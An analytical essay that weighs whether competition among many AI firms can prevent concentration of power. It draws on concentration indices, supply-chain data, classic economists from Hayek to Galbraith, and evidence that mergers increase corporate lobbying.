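# Whether many competing firms can keep AI from concentrating power

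## What concentration of power and economic decentralisation mean

Many people who study artificial intelligence (AI) worry that it will put too much power in too few hands, but they disagree about whether competition between companies can prevent that. On one view, AI concentrates power when a single firm or model dominates economic activity, and rival developers and many startups prevent this by spreading the capability. Corrigan (2025) comes close to this view in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*. He urges American policymakers to foster a "diversified, contestable, and competitive market" for AI systems, in which startups keep challenging established firms, though his main reasons are innovation and national leadership. On the opposing view, AI could concentrate power more sharply than any earlier technology, however many firms there are at the start. *Preparing for the Intelligence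 Explosion* (2025) describes how explosive growth could leave a smaller fraction of people, companies or countries with a larger fraction of the world's wealth, and how automated armies could make coups more likely.

Much of the dispute depends on whether spreading power among many firms also spreads it among many people. Nearly all the terms in that question have more than one meaning.

### Power over prices, supplies and rules

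Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants even when others resist, a wording they borrow from the sociologist Max Weber. Almost everybody has some power in this sense, but it is concentrated when a few people can make decisions that bind many others, who cannot effectively refuse, leave or remove them. A worker who can refuse an order, a customer who can go to another shop and a voter who can help remove a government each have one of these options. A right to leave is not effective, however, if there is nowhere else to go. Stead and Hobbs call concentration "extreme" only when AI lets a small group disempower most people in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

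Wealth is different from power, although writers on AI often treat them together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, puts "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" under one heading. A person can have wealth or power without the other, like a lottery winner who commands nobody or a general who commands thousands on a modest salary. A country could share out the profits of AI through taxes or dividends and still leave every decision about the systems to a handful of people.

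Companies can hold power of several kinds. Market power is the ability to set prices or other terms without losing too many customers to rivals. Abba Lerner's measure of it, from 1934, is the share of the price that exceeds the cost of making one more unit (the marginal cost):

L = (price − marginal cost) / price

On Lerner's measure, a firm that charges 10 dollars for something that costs 6 dollars to make scores 0.4, and a firm under perfect competition scores zero. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration in the AI industry's supply chain, cites an estimate by De Loecker and colleagues that average markups in the United States rose from 21% over marginal cost in 1980 to 61%. Those markups correspond to scores of about 0.17 and 0.38.

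Economic power is control over something that other people need. It often accompanies market power, but Akimitsu shows that it can be large even where the effect on prices is tiny. When an input's price rises by a small percentage, the product's cost rises by that percentage multiplied by the input's share of the cost. If an input makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, its supplier could double the price and the chip would cost only 0.1% more. But if the supplier stops selling and no substitute exists, nobody can make the chip at any price. Akimitsu's real example is gallium, a metal that some chips require in very small amounts. China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply. It put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

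Political power is the ability to shape binding rules, such as laws, taxes and court orders, that apply even to people who never chose to deal with whoever made them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly distinguishes economic power, which works through capital markets, banks and supply chains, from "authoritative" power, which works through democratic institutions, legal frameworks and corporate governance. Corporate governance fits in the second group because a company's board makes binding rules for its staff, though an employee can usually leave a company more easily than a citizen can leave a state.

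These kinds of power mix in practice. China's gallium ban was a political decision, but its force came from economic power. The definitions here leave open whether a dominant company can turn its economic position into influence over the law, because that question needs evidence.

### Decentralisation and its lookalikes

Economic decentralisation is the spread of productive assets and decisions across many independently controlled firms. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) is the classic account of its merits. Hayek argued that every economy involves planning, and that the dispute is over whether one authority plans for the whole system or many separate people make their own plans, which he called competition. He placed monopoly between the two, with organised industries doing the planning.

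His reason was that useful knowledge is scattered. People on the spot know that a machine stands idle or that a ship has room in its hold, and no central office could gather all such facts in time. Prices coordinate what these people do. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of users use less of it, though nobody orders them to and most of them don't know the cause. This argument supports decentralisation as an efficient way to use knowledge, but the claim that it also protects people from domination needs a separate argument.

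Several arrangements look like economic decentralisation but lack the independent control. The most common is delegation inside a firm. A large company may let hundreds of managers set their own budgets and prices, but formal authority stays at the top. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, assume that no contract can secure a subordinate's right to decide, because the boss can always overturn the decision. The delegation is therefore closer to a promise, which lasts as long as the boss has reason to keep it.

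A federation divides authority more firmly than a unitary state does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003), a federation's constitution typically entrenches the division, so that neither the central government nor a member unit can alter it alone, whereas the central legislature in a unitary state can usually take back the powers it has delegated. In this respect, a Swiss canton is more like an independent firm than a branch office. But federalism divides authority over citizens, not ownership of factories and data centres, so a federation could have one giant employer and a unitary state could have a hundred thousand small ones.

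Engineers also use "decentralisation" to describe systems that run on many machines. In an essay republished by FEE as *What Does Decentralization Really Mean?*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, separates the number of physical computers in a system from the number of people or organisations that ultimately control them. A content delivery network, which keeps copies of web pages on servers around the world, has many computers but is controlled by one company. An AI model can likewise run in dozens of data centres while a single developer decides what it may do, who may use it and at what price.

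### Counting firms

Market concentration, the extent to which a few firms account for most of the sales or assets in a market, is easier to measure than power. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) defines it as the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. The index ranges from near 0, when a market has very many small firms, to 10,000 (100²), when it has only one.

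Compare two markets with five firms each. In one, every firm has 20%:

5 × 20² = 2,000

In the other, one firm has 60% and four have 10%:

60² + 4 × 10² = 3,600 + 400 = 4,000

Squaring gives the big firm its weight: it has 60% of the sales and contributes 90% of the index. To make such figures easier to picture, economists divide 10,000 by the index and call the result the effective number of firms, an interpretation that Akimitsu credits to Adelman (1969). It works because *n* equal firms have 100/*n* per cent each, and *n* × (100/*n*)² comes to 10,000/*n*. The market of equals has an effective number of 5. The lopsided one has 2.5, so it is about as concentrated as a market with two or three equal rivals, although a directory would list five. (Political scientists use the same reciprocal to count the parties in a parliament.)

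American antitrust agencies treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Five equal firms exceed that threshold, while six, at 1,667, fall below it. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, from the 2023 merger guidelines, the agencies also presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the index above 1,800. The companies must then rebut the presumption. Joining firms with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab* points, since (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that amount. In the lopsided market, a merger of two of the small firms would add 200 points and trigger the presumption, even though the new firm would be only a third of the leader's size.

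These thresholds are conventions. The agencies used 1,800 from 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), a paper from the trade association ACT, notes that the 2023 guidelines stayed in place after the change of administration.

### The layers of the AI industry

An AI product depends on a supply chain with four layers. The first is chips, the specialised processors that do the calculations, along with the memory and machine tools needed to make them. The second is data centres, which house the chips and supply power and cooling. Cloud companies rent out much of this capacity. The third is models, the trained systems. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available. Some developers sell access only through their own servers, while others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters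 anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission. The fourth is applications, the products people use, such as a coding assistant or a program that drafts medical notes. Many come from startups that rent a model from another company. Chips and models both cost a great deal to develop before the first sale. This creates economies of scale, meaning that the cost per unit falls as a firm spreads the fixed expense over more output.

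Concentration varies widely between layers. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Akimitsu calculated or collected the index for several parts of the chain as of July 2026, and the effective numbers follow from the index by division.

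| Part of the supply chain | Layer | HHI | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | Chips | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging (joining logic and memory) | Chips | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Data centres | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of models through OpenRouter | Models | 1,149 | 8.7 |

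The last row is the weakest because OpenRouter passes requests to many companies' models, so its data leaves out people who open a chatbot directly. The result also depends on what one counts. When Akimitsu groups frontier models by the organisation that made them, the index for 2025 is around 490, or about 20 effective developers. Grouping them by country gives about 5,539 for the first seven months of 2026, or fewer than two effective countries. The number of developers matters to a business choosing a model, and the number of countries matters to a government that fears being cut off.

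Measuring each layer with its own index also doesn't show when one company works in several layers. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, which presents research by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, warns that AI firms will have growing incentives to integrate with suppliers of chips and data and with sellers of consumer products. Google already designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and sells applications, but each index covers only its business in that layer.

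All this would matter less if AI were a niche product. Akimitsu, like many economists, classes it as a general-purpose technology, meaning one used across most of the economy that keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity, the standard example, powered lamps and factory motors and later made the refrigerator and the computer possible. A company that controls a bottleneck in such a technology has customers in almost every trade, while the sole maker of piano wire has a hold only over piano makers.

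### Two hard cases

Economists do not treat the index as a direct measure of power. Akimitsu cites Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes a dashboard for AI markets that also tracks how often new firms enter, how often customers switch and who has access to strategic inputs. Even a perfect dashboard of this kind would be hard to apply in two cases.

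Suppose that one company owns all the water pipes in a country, so the index stands at 10,000 and customers cannot leave without moving abroad. Suppose also that a regulator sets the price, requires the company to connect everyone on the same terms and can give the licence to another operator, and that voters can replace the politicians who appoint the regulator. The company still has a monopoly, but it has little market power, since it cannot choose its price, and little economic power, since it may not cut anybody off. A count of firms would rate this market as concentrated as possible, but by the definition above the company holds no concentrated power, because its customers have a working way to remove it. Much of the power has gone to the regulator, so whether power is concentrated depends on whom the regulator answers to. If the company can choose its own overseers or mislead them about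 its costs, customers lose this protection even though the index stays the same.

In the opposite case, a hundred firms each have 1% of the market, but one person holds a controlling stake in all of them. If the firms are counted separately, the index is 100 × 1² = 100, about as low as real markets go, and the effective number is 100. Yet the owner can appoint every board, set one price and have all hundred firms turn away the same customer. If firms under common control are counted as one, the index is 10,000. The U.S. agencies reason similarly about mergers, which according to the U.S. Department of Justice typically eliminate a competitor by bringing two firms under common control.

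Partial control is harder to spot. If she controls only 40 of the hundred firms, the corrected index is 40² + 60 × 1² = 1,660, which is below the agencies' line for a highly concentrated market even though one person directs two-fifths of it. Separately owned firms can also be under common control. In the essay that FEE republished, Buterin points out that the safety of a blockchain often depends on the assumption that many small participants decide independently. He doubts that this is realistic for Bitcoin when the people behind 90% of its computing power can turn up at the same conference.

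## The argument that competition between firms disperses power

The case for relying on competition is much older than AI, and its supporters seldom set it out step by step. Laid out that way, it has four premises:

1. *Dominance brings political power.* A company that dominates an economy's most important technology can turn that position into influence over laws and governments.
2. *AI can sustain several independent rivals.* The cost of building leading models leaves room for a number of companies that make their own decisions.
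3. *Startups spread capability further.* Many smaller companies, which build on the leading models or compete with them, put the technology into more hands.
4. *Power spread over firms is power spread over people.* Where no company dominates, customers, workers and citizens can still refuse, leave or remove whoever makes decisions about them.

If all four hold, AI will not concentrate power as long as many firms compete.

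The conclusion depends on some of these premises more than others. If dominance brought no political power, an AI monopoly would overcharge people without ruling them, and competition would only address high prices. The argument needs the stronger premise that dominance is the main way AI concentrates power. A government that used AI to replace its soldiers and officials would gain power over its citizens even if it bought the systems from ten competing suppliers. If AI cannot sustain several rivals, the proposed protection is unavailable. If startups spread little capability, the argument applies less widely but still holds, since a few large rivals could restrain one another. The step from dispersing power among firms to dispersing it among people matters most, because without it AI could produce a hundred powerful firms and a population with no say over any of them.

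### The power to go elsewhere

Defenders of that step usually appeal to exit, the ability to take one's business, labour or supplies elsewhere. The economist Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that other sellers protect the customer from coercion by any one seller, and that other employers protect the worker in the same way.

Some arithmetic shows how much protection this gives. Suppose that an AI service is worth 100 dollars a month to a small business after it has paid the bill. A rival's service would be worth 90 dollars, and the trouble of moving comes to 5 dollars a month. The most that the current supplier can worsen its terms before the business leaves is:

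value of staying − value of the best alternative + cost of moving = 100 − 90 + 5 = 15 dollars

If the supplier has no rival, the customer's only alternative is to do without AI, which is worth nothing to them, so the supplier can impose a burden of up to 100 dollars. That burden could be a higher price, a demand for the customer's data, or a demand for silence about the supplier's faults. One good substitute that is easy to switch to also protects the customer better than ten poor ones.

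Being able to go to another company matters just as much to people whom one company turns away. Suppose five companies each independently reject one applicant in five. The chance that all five reject the same person is (1/5)⁵, or 1 in 3,125. If they share a blacklist, the chance is 1 in 5. The number of companies is the same in both cases, so the protection comes from the companies making their decisions independently.

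From 1947, the Hollywood studios refused to hire suspected communists. Friedman condemned this blacklist as collusion that destroyed freedom, but he also thought the market had undermined it, because producers could make money by hiring banned writers under false names. One of them, Dalton Trumbo, won an Academy Award as "Robert Rich". This is fair evidence that the pursuit of profit weakens a boycott, but the blacklist took more than a decade to break down, and many careers ended before it did.

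Friedman and Hayek both worried most about the state. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), his warning against central planning, Hayek made a claim about domination that is absent from his later essay on local knowledge. He argued that people can decide what to do with their lives only because many independent owners control the means of production. He thought that a badly paid unskilled workman in Britain, where he was writing, had more freedom to shape his life than many employers in Nazi Germany. Critics of the state risk their livelihoods when it is the only employer, but otherwise they can find work, and perhaps a rich patron, outside its control.

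In a reply to Friedman excerpted in the blog post *Milton Friedman Elegant Tombstones* (2012), the political theorist C. B. Macpherson argued that Friedman's case was incomplete because exchange is fully voluntary only if people are free to make no exchange at all, not just to refuse a particular one. A worker with no savings can turn down any one employer but not all of them. In the arithmetic above, going without a job has a large negative value for this worker, so employers as a group can impose a great deal, though competition still limits what any one of them can add.

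### Size as a danger in itself

Louis Brandeis, an American lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, was more afraid of private power. In *Other People's Money and How the Bankers Use It*, Brandeis (1913) described how practically every large enterprise needed the participation or approval of investment bankers. American industry had to come to these bankers for money, even though they did not own most of it.

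In "A Curse of Bigness", a chapter of *Other People's Money*, Brandeis traces how such a position grows. The New Haven railroad spent over 200 million dollars on the securities of some 121 other companies, including railways, steamship lines and gasworks. Few if any of them had been clients of the bank J. P. Morgan & Co. before. Afterwards Morgan handled their financing, and the independent bankers who had served them disappeared or became its satellites. Mergers in transport had therefore left companies with fewer choices of banker, which an index of concentration among railways would not show. Brandeis wanted anyone who proposed such a combination to bear the burden of justifying it.

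He also objected to size where nobody had a monopoly. In *The Last Autonomist*, Adelstein (2016) points out that a country dentist may have more power over price than the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie ever had. Brandeis and his allies objected even to low prices, because large firms used them to drive out small ones. They valued a society of independent proprietors who exercised their own judgement and answered for the results, and they thought an employee in a large hierarchy did neither. Five giant AI companies that cut their prices every month would still have appalled him, even though customers could easily switch between them. His position is therefore more demanding than the four premises. Unlike them, it also means giving up the low prices that can come with size, as they did for Carnegie, whose steel was cheap because his works were big.

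### When rivals impose the same terms

The option to switch companies does not protect a customer from a condition that every company imposes. Suppose all five AI companies impose a condition that costs the small business 40 dollars a month. Staying is now worth 60 dollars and moving is worth 90 − 40 − 5 = 45 dollars, so the business stays. The condition does not affect this choice because the business bears the same cost either way. That cost can rise to 100 dollars a month before the business gives up AI altogether, which is the same limit as under a monopoly.

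Each company does have a reason to break ranks, since it could drop the condition and take the others' customers. Economists often model the temptation as follows. Let *n* equal firms share a fixed profit in every period. A firm that cheats takes the whole profit once and gets nothing afterwards, because the others retaliate. If δ is the value today of a dollar earned in the next period, loyalty pays when:

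(1/*n*) × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

With five firms, δ must be at least 0.8, and with twenty it must be at least 0.95. More firms do make collusion harder. But a "period" here is the time that rivals take to notice cheating and respond. If they need a month, δ is around 0.99 for an ordinary business, and even twenty firms could hold together in principle. (Real cartels also quarrel over shares and face new entrants, which the model leaves out.)

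Companies can therefore strengthen collusion by making prices easy to see. Galbraith (2001), in *The Essential Galbraith*, describes how the American steel and cement industries used a "basing-point" system that let any producer work out the approved price at every place of delivery. This made it hard to give secret discounts, whether by accident or on purpose. Companies can also arrive at the same terms separately, without such a system. The standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all barred customers from using their services to build competing models. Each company has an obvious reason of its own for this rule, but a customer who wants to build a competing model faces the same restriction at all three.

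### Why the ordoliberals wanted a strong state

By 1930, a great many German firms belonged to cartels and did not compete with one another. According to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, the Imperial Court ruled in 1897 that cartel contracts bound their members. A company therefore could not leave a cartel against the will of the others, and the model depends on firms being able to leave. ProMarket puts the number of cartels in 1930 at about 2,500, while *Taming Giants* (Küsters and Oakes, 2021) puts it at 2,100, up from four in 1865.

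The economist Walter Eucken and the lawyer Franz Böhm drew their theory from this experience. They helped found the Freiburg School in the 1930s, and their doctrine became known as ordoliberalism. Vanberg (2004), in *The Freiburg School*, explains that Böhm saw economic power as the ability of inferior suppliers to keep customers away from better alternatives. Competition removes that ability, and Böhm called competition "the most magnificent and most ingenious instrument of deprivation of power in history". He and Eucken meant only competition through better service. A company can also win by blocking its rivals' access to customers, but this leaves customers with less choice.

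They thought that competition of the right kind would not last by itself. Every company likes competition among its suppliers but would rather not face it in its own trade. A company that gets a tariff or a cartel gains at everyone else's expense, but if all companies get one, nearly everyone ends up worse off than under general competition. Vanberg recognises this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by breaking a rule that all would choose to live under. Solving it requires an enforcer who can refuse such protection to every company.

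The ordoliberals used "strong state" to mean one that sets general rules, applies them to all and lacks the authority to grant privileges. They did not mean a large or authoritarian state. Eucken believed that the growth of government in his time had brought it under the control of interest groups, because a state that hands out more favours attracts more people who want them. *Exploring the Ordoliberal Paradigm* (Deutscher and Makris, 2016) describes a similar ordoliberal verdict on the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between 1919 and 1933, which they considered weak because it let private companies decide the rules of the game.

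The ordoliberals differed most clearly from advocates of leaving markets alone on cartels. Murray Rothbard, an American libertarian, held that a cartel is a voluntary contract between producers and as legitimate as a sale. Rothbard's *Power and Market* restricts coercion to violence, so a person whom all five suppliers turn away has not been coerced. Eucken had earlier argued, to the contrary, that freedom of contract must not be used to abolish freedom of contract. The two sides agree about the facts of such a case but disagree about whether a refusal can ever be an exercise of power. If concentrated power means decisions that people cannot effectively refuse or escape, a joint refusal by every supplier of something essential counts. The ordoliberals also opposed detailed intervention, including subsidies to favoured industries. They compared good policy to gardening, because a gardener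 tends the conditions for growth but does not build the plants.

The ordoliberals asked governments to guard competition, even though governments had themselves created many monopolies through tariffs and patents. Vanberg says the ordoliberals knew this was a problem. Eucken proposed reforming the political constitution as well, but he died in 1950 without working out how. The problem also matters for the argument about AI, whose supporters want competition to stop companies from capturing the state. If Eucken was right, competition survives only where companies have not already captured the state.

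### Galbraith's rival idea

In a 1952 chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith accepted that when a market has only a few large sellers, they often stop competing on price. He argued that strong buyers or organised workers on the other side of the market restrained these sellers, and that his colleagues were wrong to look for protection in competition between sellers. He called this restraint "countervailing power". A company with market power earns extra profit, which gives the people it deals with a reason to organise and take some of it back.

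His main example was steel. In the early 1920s American steelworkers still worked twelve hours a day and 72 hours a week. An overcharged customer could go to another mill or buy no steel, but a worker normally had to work and could not move. A union gave workers the leverage they lacked because they could not leave. Retail chains did something similar for shoppers, since they could threaten to make their own goods or keep a manufacturer guessing about the next order.

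Galbraith's account of house-building challenges the idea that having many firms disperses power. Thousands of small builders competed for customers, but each bought materials in small amounts from powerful suppliers. He doubted that even more competition among the builders would make houses much cheaper, because the price of a house depended largely on suppliers' prices and the cost of labour.

Countervailing power also has limits. Galbraith argued that it stops working when demand is very strong, because a seller with plenty of other buyers can ignore even a large customer. If so, buyers of AI chips would struggle to bargain during a shortage. Some groups also cannot organise without help. In a passage quoted in Bunk's *The Forgotten Economic Idea Democrats Need to Rediscover*, Galbraith predicted that supporting weak bargaining positions would become the mark of American liberalism. *Galbraith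 and Economic Power* finds that some of his later books treated government as the main check on corporations. Like Eucken, he came to rely on the state, but he wanted it to strengthen the weaker side, while Eucken wanted it to forbid privileges.

Alex Chalmers of the Cosmos Institute applies the idea to AI in an essay that Belshaw quotes at length in *The concentration of power in AI labs*. Chalmers proposes that professional bodies, universities and open-source communities govern the use of AI in their own fields, so that developers would have to satisfy many different groups. A hospital association, for instance, could set the conditions on which its members buy diagnostic software. Chalmers concedes that only a few companies would still make the most powerful models.

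### The argument applied to AI

Among writers on AI, Corrigan is the closest to the ordoliberals. He defines a contestable and competitive market as one that firms can enter and leave fairly easily, and in which no single firm has outsized power over the others. Ease of entry matters because the threat of a newcomer can discipline an established company. He cites AT&T, which invented the answering machine while it had a telephone monopoly but withheld it for fear of harming its own business. A 1956 antitrust settlement made the company license over 7,800 patents for free. Corrigan wants the government to use antitrust law and other tools to keep the AI market open, and he warns against a "digital monoculture" in which a few developers build nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses. Customers who switched from one of these developers to another could still encounter the same faults.

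He also shows that formally independent companies can still be closely tied. In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest 10 billion dollars in OpenAI in cash and computing credits. In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was to receive 75% of its profits until it had recovered the investment. The companies have since renegotiated, but for a time anyone listing AI developers would have counted them as two rivals despite these ties.

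Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks and of a venture fund, worries instead about a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the most advanced AI only if a handful of private companies let them. His example, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen the answers given to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic withdrew the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects, much as Brandeis had about the bankers, that the company had assumed the decision was its own to make.

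Konwinski does not think more companies would be enough if they were all closed. He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a research commons that would give independent scientists access to leading models and enough computing power to work at the frontier. His precedent is the internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open to everyone. The comparison makes the proposal look somewhat more feasible than it is, because copying a protocol costs almost nothing, while he estimates that a new frontier model costs billions. He accepts that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that having less money would lead its researchers to ideas those companies have overlooked.

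Investors in startups make a version of the argument that gives government a smaller role. In "The Little Tech Agenda" (2024), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that bad government policy was the greatest threat to startups and that established companies use regulation to shut newcomers out. Their firm profits when the startups in its portfolio rise in value, and it has also invested in frontier developers, including OpenAI and xAI. Their argument could still be sound. A law that costs $1 million to comply with would take a tenth of the revenue of a company with $10 million in sales, but a negligible share of Google's.

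When one of the largest technology companies makes the best offer for a startup, the startup's investors gain by selling, but customers lose a possible alternative to the buyer. Küsters and Oakes argue that frequent acquisitions of this kind have continued to concentrate power in these companies despite the growth of venture capital.

These authors would judge the same market differently. If five closed AI companies of equal size, lightly regulated, rented their models to thousands of startups, the investors would have most of what they ask for. Corrigan would want to know whether a sixth company could enter, and whether the owners of the data centres favoured their own models. Konwinski would still see a permissioned frontier, with five companies deciding who gets access. Corrigan and the investors would also disagree about whether a competition authority should block the five from buying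 promising startups, since that would please Corrigan but cost the investors some of their most profitable sales.

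## Whether market dominance turns into political power

The first premise is that companies with market power try harder than others to influence government, and that they succeed. The evidence that they try harder is much better than the evidence that they succeed.

### The Medici vicious circle

*Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the banking family that ruled Florence, in which a company uses money to gain political power and then uses that power to make more money. Firms in very competitive markets rarely start the circle. According to ProMarket's summary of the argument, they are so small that lobbying would cost more than their share of the benefit, and competition leaves them no excess profits to spend on it.

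Dominant companies have money to spend on political influence, and they also have more to protect. High profits tempt governments to take a share, so a company may want political allies to protect its profits as well as to increase them. A dominant company can also make more believable promises. Where cash bribes are illegal and rare, a company can offer officials the prospect of a job after they leave office, but that prospect is worth little unless the company will still be prosperous by then. Zingales gives the example of Citigroup. The 1998 merger that created it combined a bank with an insurance company, which the law prohibited. Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary, worked to change the law, left office in July 1999 and joined Citigroup that October on $15 million a year. This does not prove a bargain, since Rubin may have favoured the change anyway.

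The circle can last a very long time. The English East India Company received a 15-year monopoly in 1600 and kept at least part of it until 1833 through loans to the Treasury, lobbying and bribes. But governments can break the circle. The United States banned direct corporate contributions to federal candidates in 1907, strengthened its antitrust law in 1914 and broke up large banking and utility groups in the 1930s. Zingales therefore treats the circle as a risk. Its size depends on factors such as the independence of the courts and the press, the rules on campaign money and voters' views of big business.

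### Why a few firms lobby more easily than many

Suppose that a rule is worth $90 million to an industry and costs $20 million to lobby for. With nine equal firms, each gains $10 million, so none will pay the $20 million alone. With three, each gains $30 million, so any one of them would come out $10 million ahead even if the other two paid nothing. If *V* is the value of the rule, *C* the cost of lobbying and *n* the number of equal firms, one firm will pay alone when:

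*V*/*n* > *C*, or *n* < *V*/*C*

Here *V*/*C* is 4.5, so an industry of four firms or fewer would lobby without any cooperation. Nine firms could split the cost at about $2.2 million each and all gain, but each would gain more if the other eight paid. This free-rider problem depends on the size of the largest firm as well as the number of firms. If one of the nine had 40% of the sales and gained in proportion, the rule would be worth $36 million to it, and it would pay for the lobbying alone.

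The example assumes that the rule is worth $90 million however many firms there are. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, argue that competition shrinks this total as well. In their model the price of a product is *A* + *R* − *Q*, where *A* reflects the size of the market, *Q* is the industry's output and *R* is the help that firms get from a favourable rule, such as a tax on a competing product. Each unit costs 1 to make. Extended to *n* equal firms, the model gives the industry a total profit of:

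*n*(*A* + *R* − 1)² / (*n* + 1)²

If *A* is 11 and lobbying raises *R* from 0 to 2, a monopolist's profit rises from 25 to 36, a gain of 11. The combined profit of nine competing firms rises from 9 to just under 13, a gain of about 4, because each firm responds to the stronger demand by producing more, which holds down the price. The nine firms would therefore have less reason to lobby than the monopolist, even if they could share the cost perfectly.

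Both mechanisms assume that all the firms want the same rule. If a market leader lobbies for a rule and its challenger lobbies against it, a merger between them ends that opposition. Total spending on lobbying may then fall even as the merged company finds it easier to get the rules it wants.

### A politician who wants to stay useful

Zingales's circle has no obvious stopping point in the market itself, but the model in *Market Competition and Political Influence* (Foarta, Callander and Sugaya, 2021) does. Two firms compete and invest in technology that lowers their costs. A self-interested policymaker can shut out the trailing firm by setting a minimum technical standard that only the leader meets, and the leader gives the policymaker part of its extra profit in return. At first, much as Zingales describes, a technical lead brings political protection, which helps the leader stay ahead.

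Protection is worth the difference between the leader's profit as a monopolist and its profit against its rival. Suppose these profits are 100 and 60, so protection is worth 40. If the leader improves its technology until the profits are 120 and 115, protection is worth only 5, and the leader will pay little for it. The policymaker doesn't want to become irrelevant, so when the lead grows too large, she withdraws protection and hopes the other firm catches up.

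This limit on the circle does little for customers. The leader foresees when it would lose protection and stops investing just before then. The market settles into a protected monopoly with stagnant technology, and the leader invests at most as much as it would have if the policymaker had always protected it, and typically less. In another version of the model, the weaker firm gives up for good after being excluded for long enough. The policymaker then loses her leverage and the leader invests more, but it still ends up a monopolist.

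The model leaves out voters, and the only thing the leading firm can want from government is protection from one rival. An AI company's interest in politics need not fade as its lead grows. A company far ahead of its competitors might not need a technical standard that excluded them, but it would still care about liability, taxes and government contracts.

### What companies did after they merged

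Brandeis suspected that firms with market power would seek political power, and Cowgill and colleagues tested this with American mergers. They matched companies with public accounts from 1999 to 2017 to federal records of lobbying and campaign contributions. Because a buyer usually grows when it absorbs another company, they added up the spending of all the firms that would eventually merge, from the beginning of the period, instead of looking only at the buyer's. They also adjusted for the firms' combined revenue. If two companies spent $300,000 each before a merger and the new one spends $740,000, the rise is $140,000.

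Companies choose when to merge, so the researchers used two methods to separate the effect of merging on lobbying from whatever led the firms to merge. An event study compared each group of firms before and after its mergers, using firms that had not merged as controls and allowing for trends in each industry and the election cycle. The estimated average rise in lobbying spending was about $140,000 a year. The other method used the fact that mergers come in waves. A company that earns most of its revenue in an industry where mergers have become common is more likely to merge, for reasons that should have little to do with its own political plans. This method gave a larger estimate, about $300,000 a year. Across both methods, the rise was roughly 15% to 35% of what merging firms had typically spent on lobbying.

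The change also lasted. In the event study, a merger made a company about 1.5 percentage points more likely to have opened its first in-house lobbying office, a sizeable increase given that only 8% of companies lobbied at all at the start. After opening one, companies lobbied in 87% of the remaining half-years. The effects were stronger for large firms and for mergers within one industry, as the theory predicts. Companies showed little sign of having lobbied more beforehand to get the merger approved.

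The results for campaign contributions were weaker. Contributions from companies' political action committees (PACs), the funds through which they give to candidates, rose by about $8,000 a year on the first method and $20,000 on the second, and some of the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. An earlier study by McCarty and Shahshahani, which Cowgill and colleagues cite, did not find a strong relationship between an industry's concentration and the concentration of its lobbying. The merger study is better able to detect an effect because it follows the same firms through a sudden change, but Cowgill and colleagues call their results far from conclusive.

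The study's main limitation is that it measured spending, not influence. It did not trace which policies the extra money was for, or whether companies got them. Zingales thinks spending can even be misleading, because officials may accommodate a powerful company without being paid to. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, or 0.02% of its revenue. He would rather judge influence by results, and notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) dropped its antitrust case against Google although its staff had concluded that the company broke the law. But the commissioners voted unanimously, and they may have disagreed with the staff. Zingales also cites a study by Lambert, which found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to begin enforcement action against banks that lobbied. This is closer to evidence of influence, though banks that lobby may differ from other banks in ways that also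 matter to regulators.

### Political power without a dominant firm

Small firms can overcome the free-rider problem if they organise, as car dealers and farmers have in the United States, though neither trade has a dominant firm. The country has thousands of car dealers, and most states have laws that stop established carmakers from selling new cars directly to the public. It also has nearly two million farms, and the federal government pays a large part of their crop insurance premiums.

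The economist Mancur Olson explained in the 1960s how scattered groups manage to lobby. Their associations offer members services that outsiders cannot get, such as cheap insurance or training, and spend part of the dues on lobbying. Being scattered can even help, because almost every legislator has some car dealers or farmers among the voters at home. Bombardini and Trebbi found that firms in concentrated industries are more likely to lobby alone, while those in competitive industries are more likely to lobby through trade associations. Competition may therefore affect how an industry lobbies more than whether it lobbies at all.

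Mergers also appear to strengthen trade associations. In the merger study, each merger in an industry was accompanied by a rise of roughly $300,000 to $400,000 a year in lobbying spending by the industry's associations. A company can also have political power without dominating its market. Zingales gives the example of a town's main employer, which has great influence there even if it faces stiff competition everywhere else.

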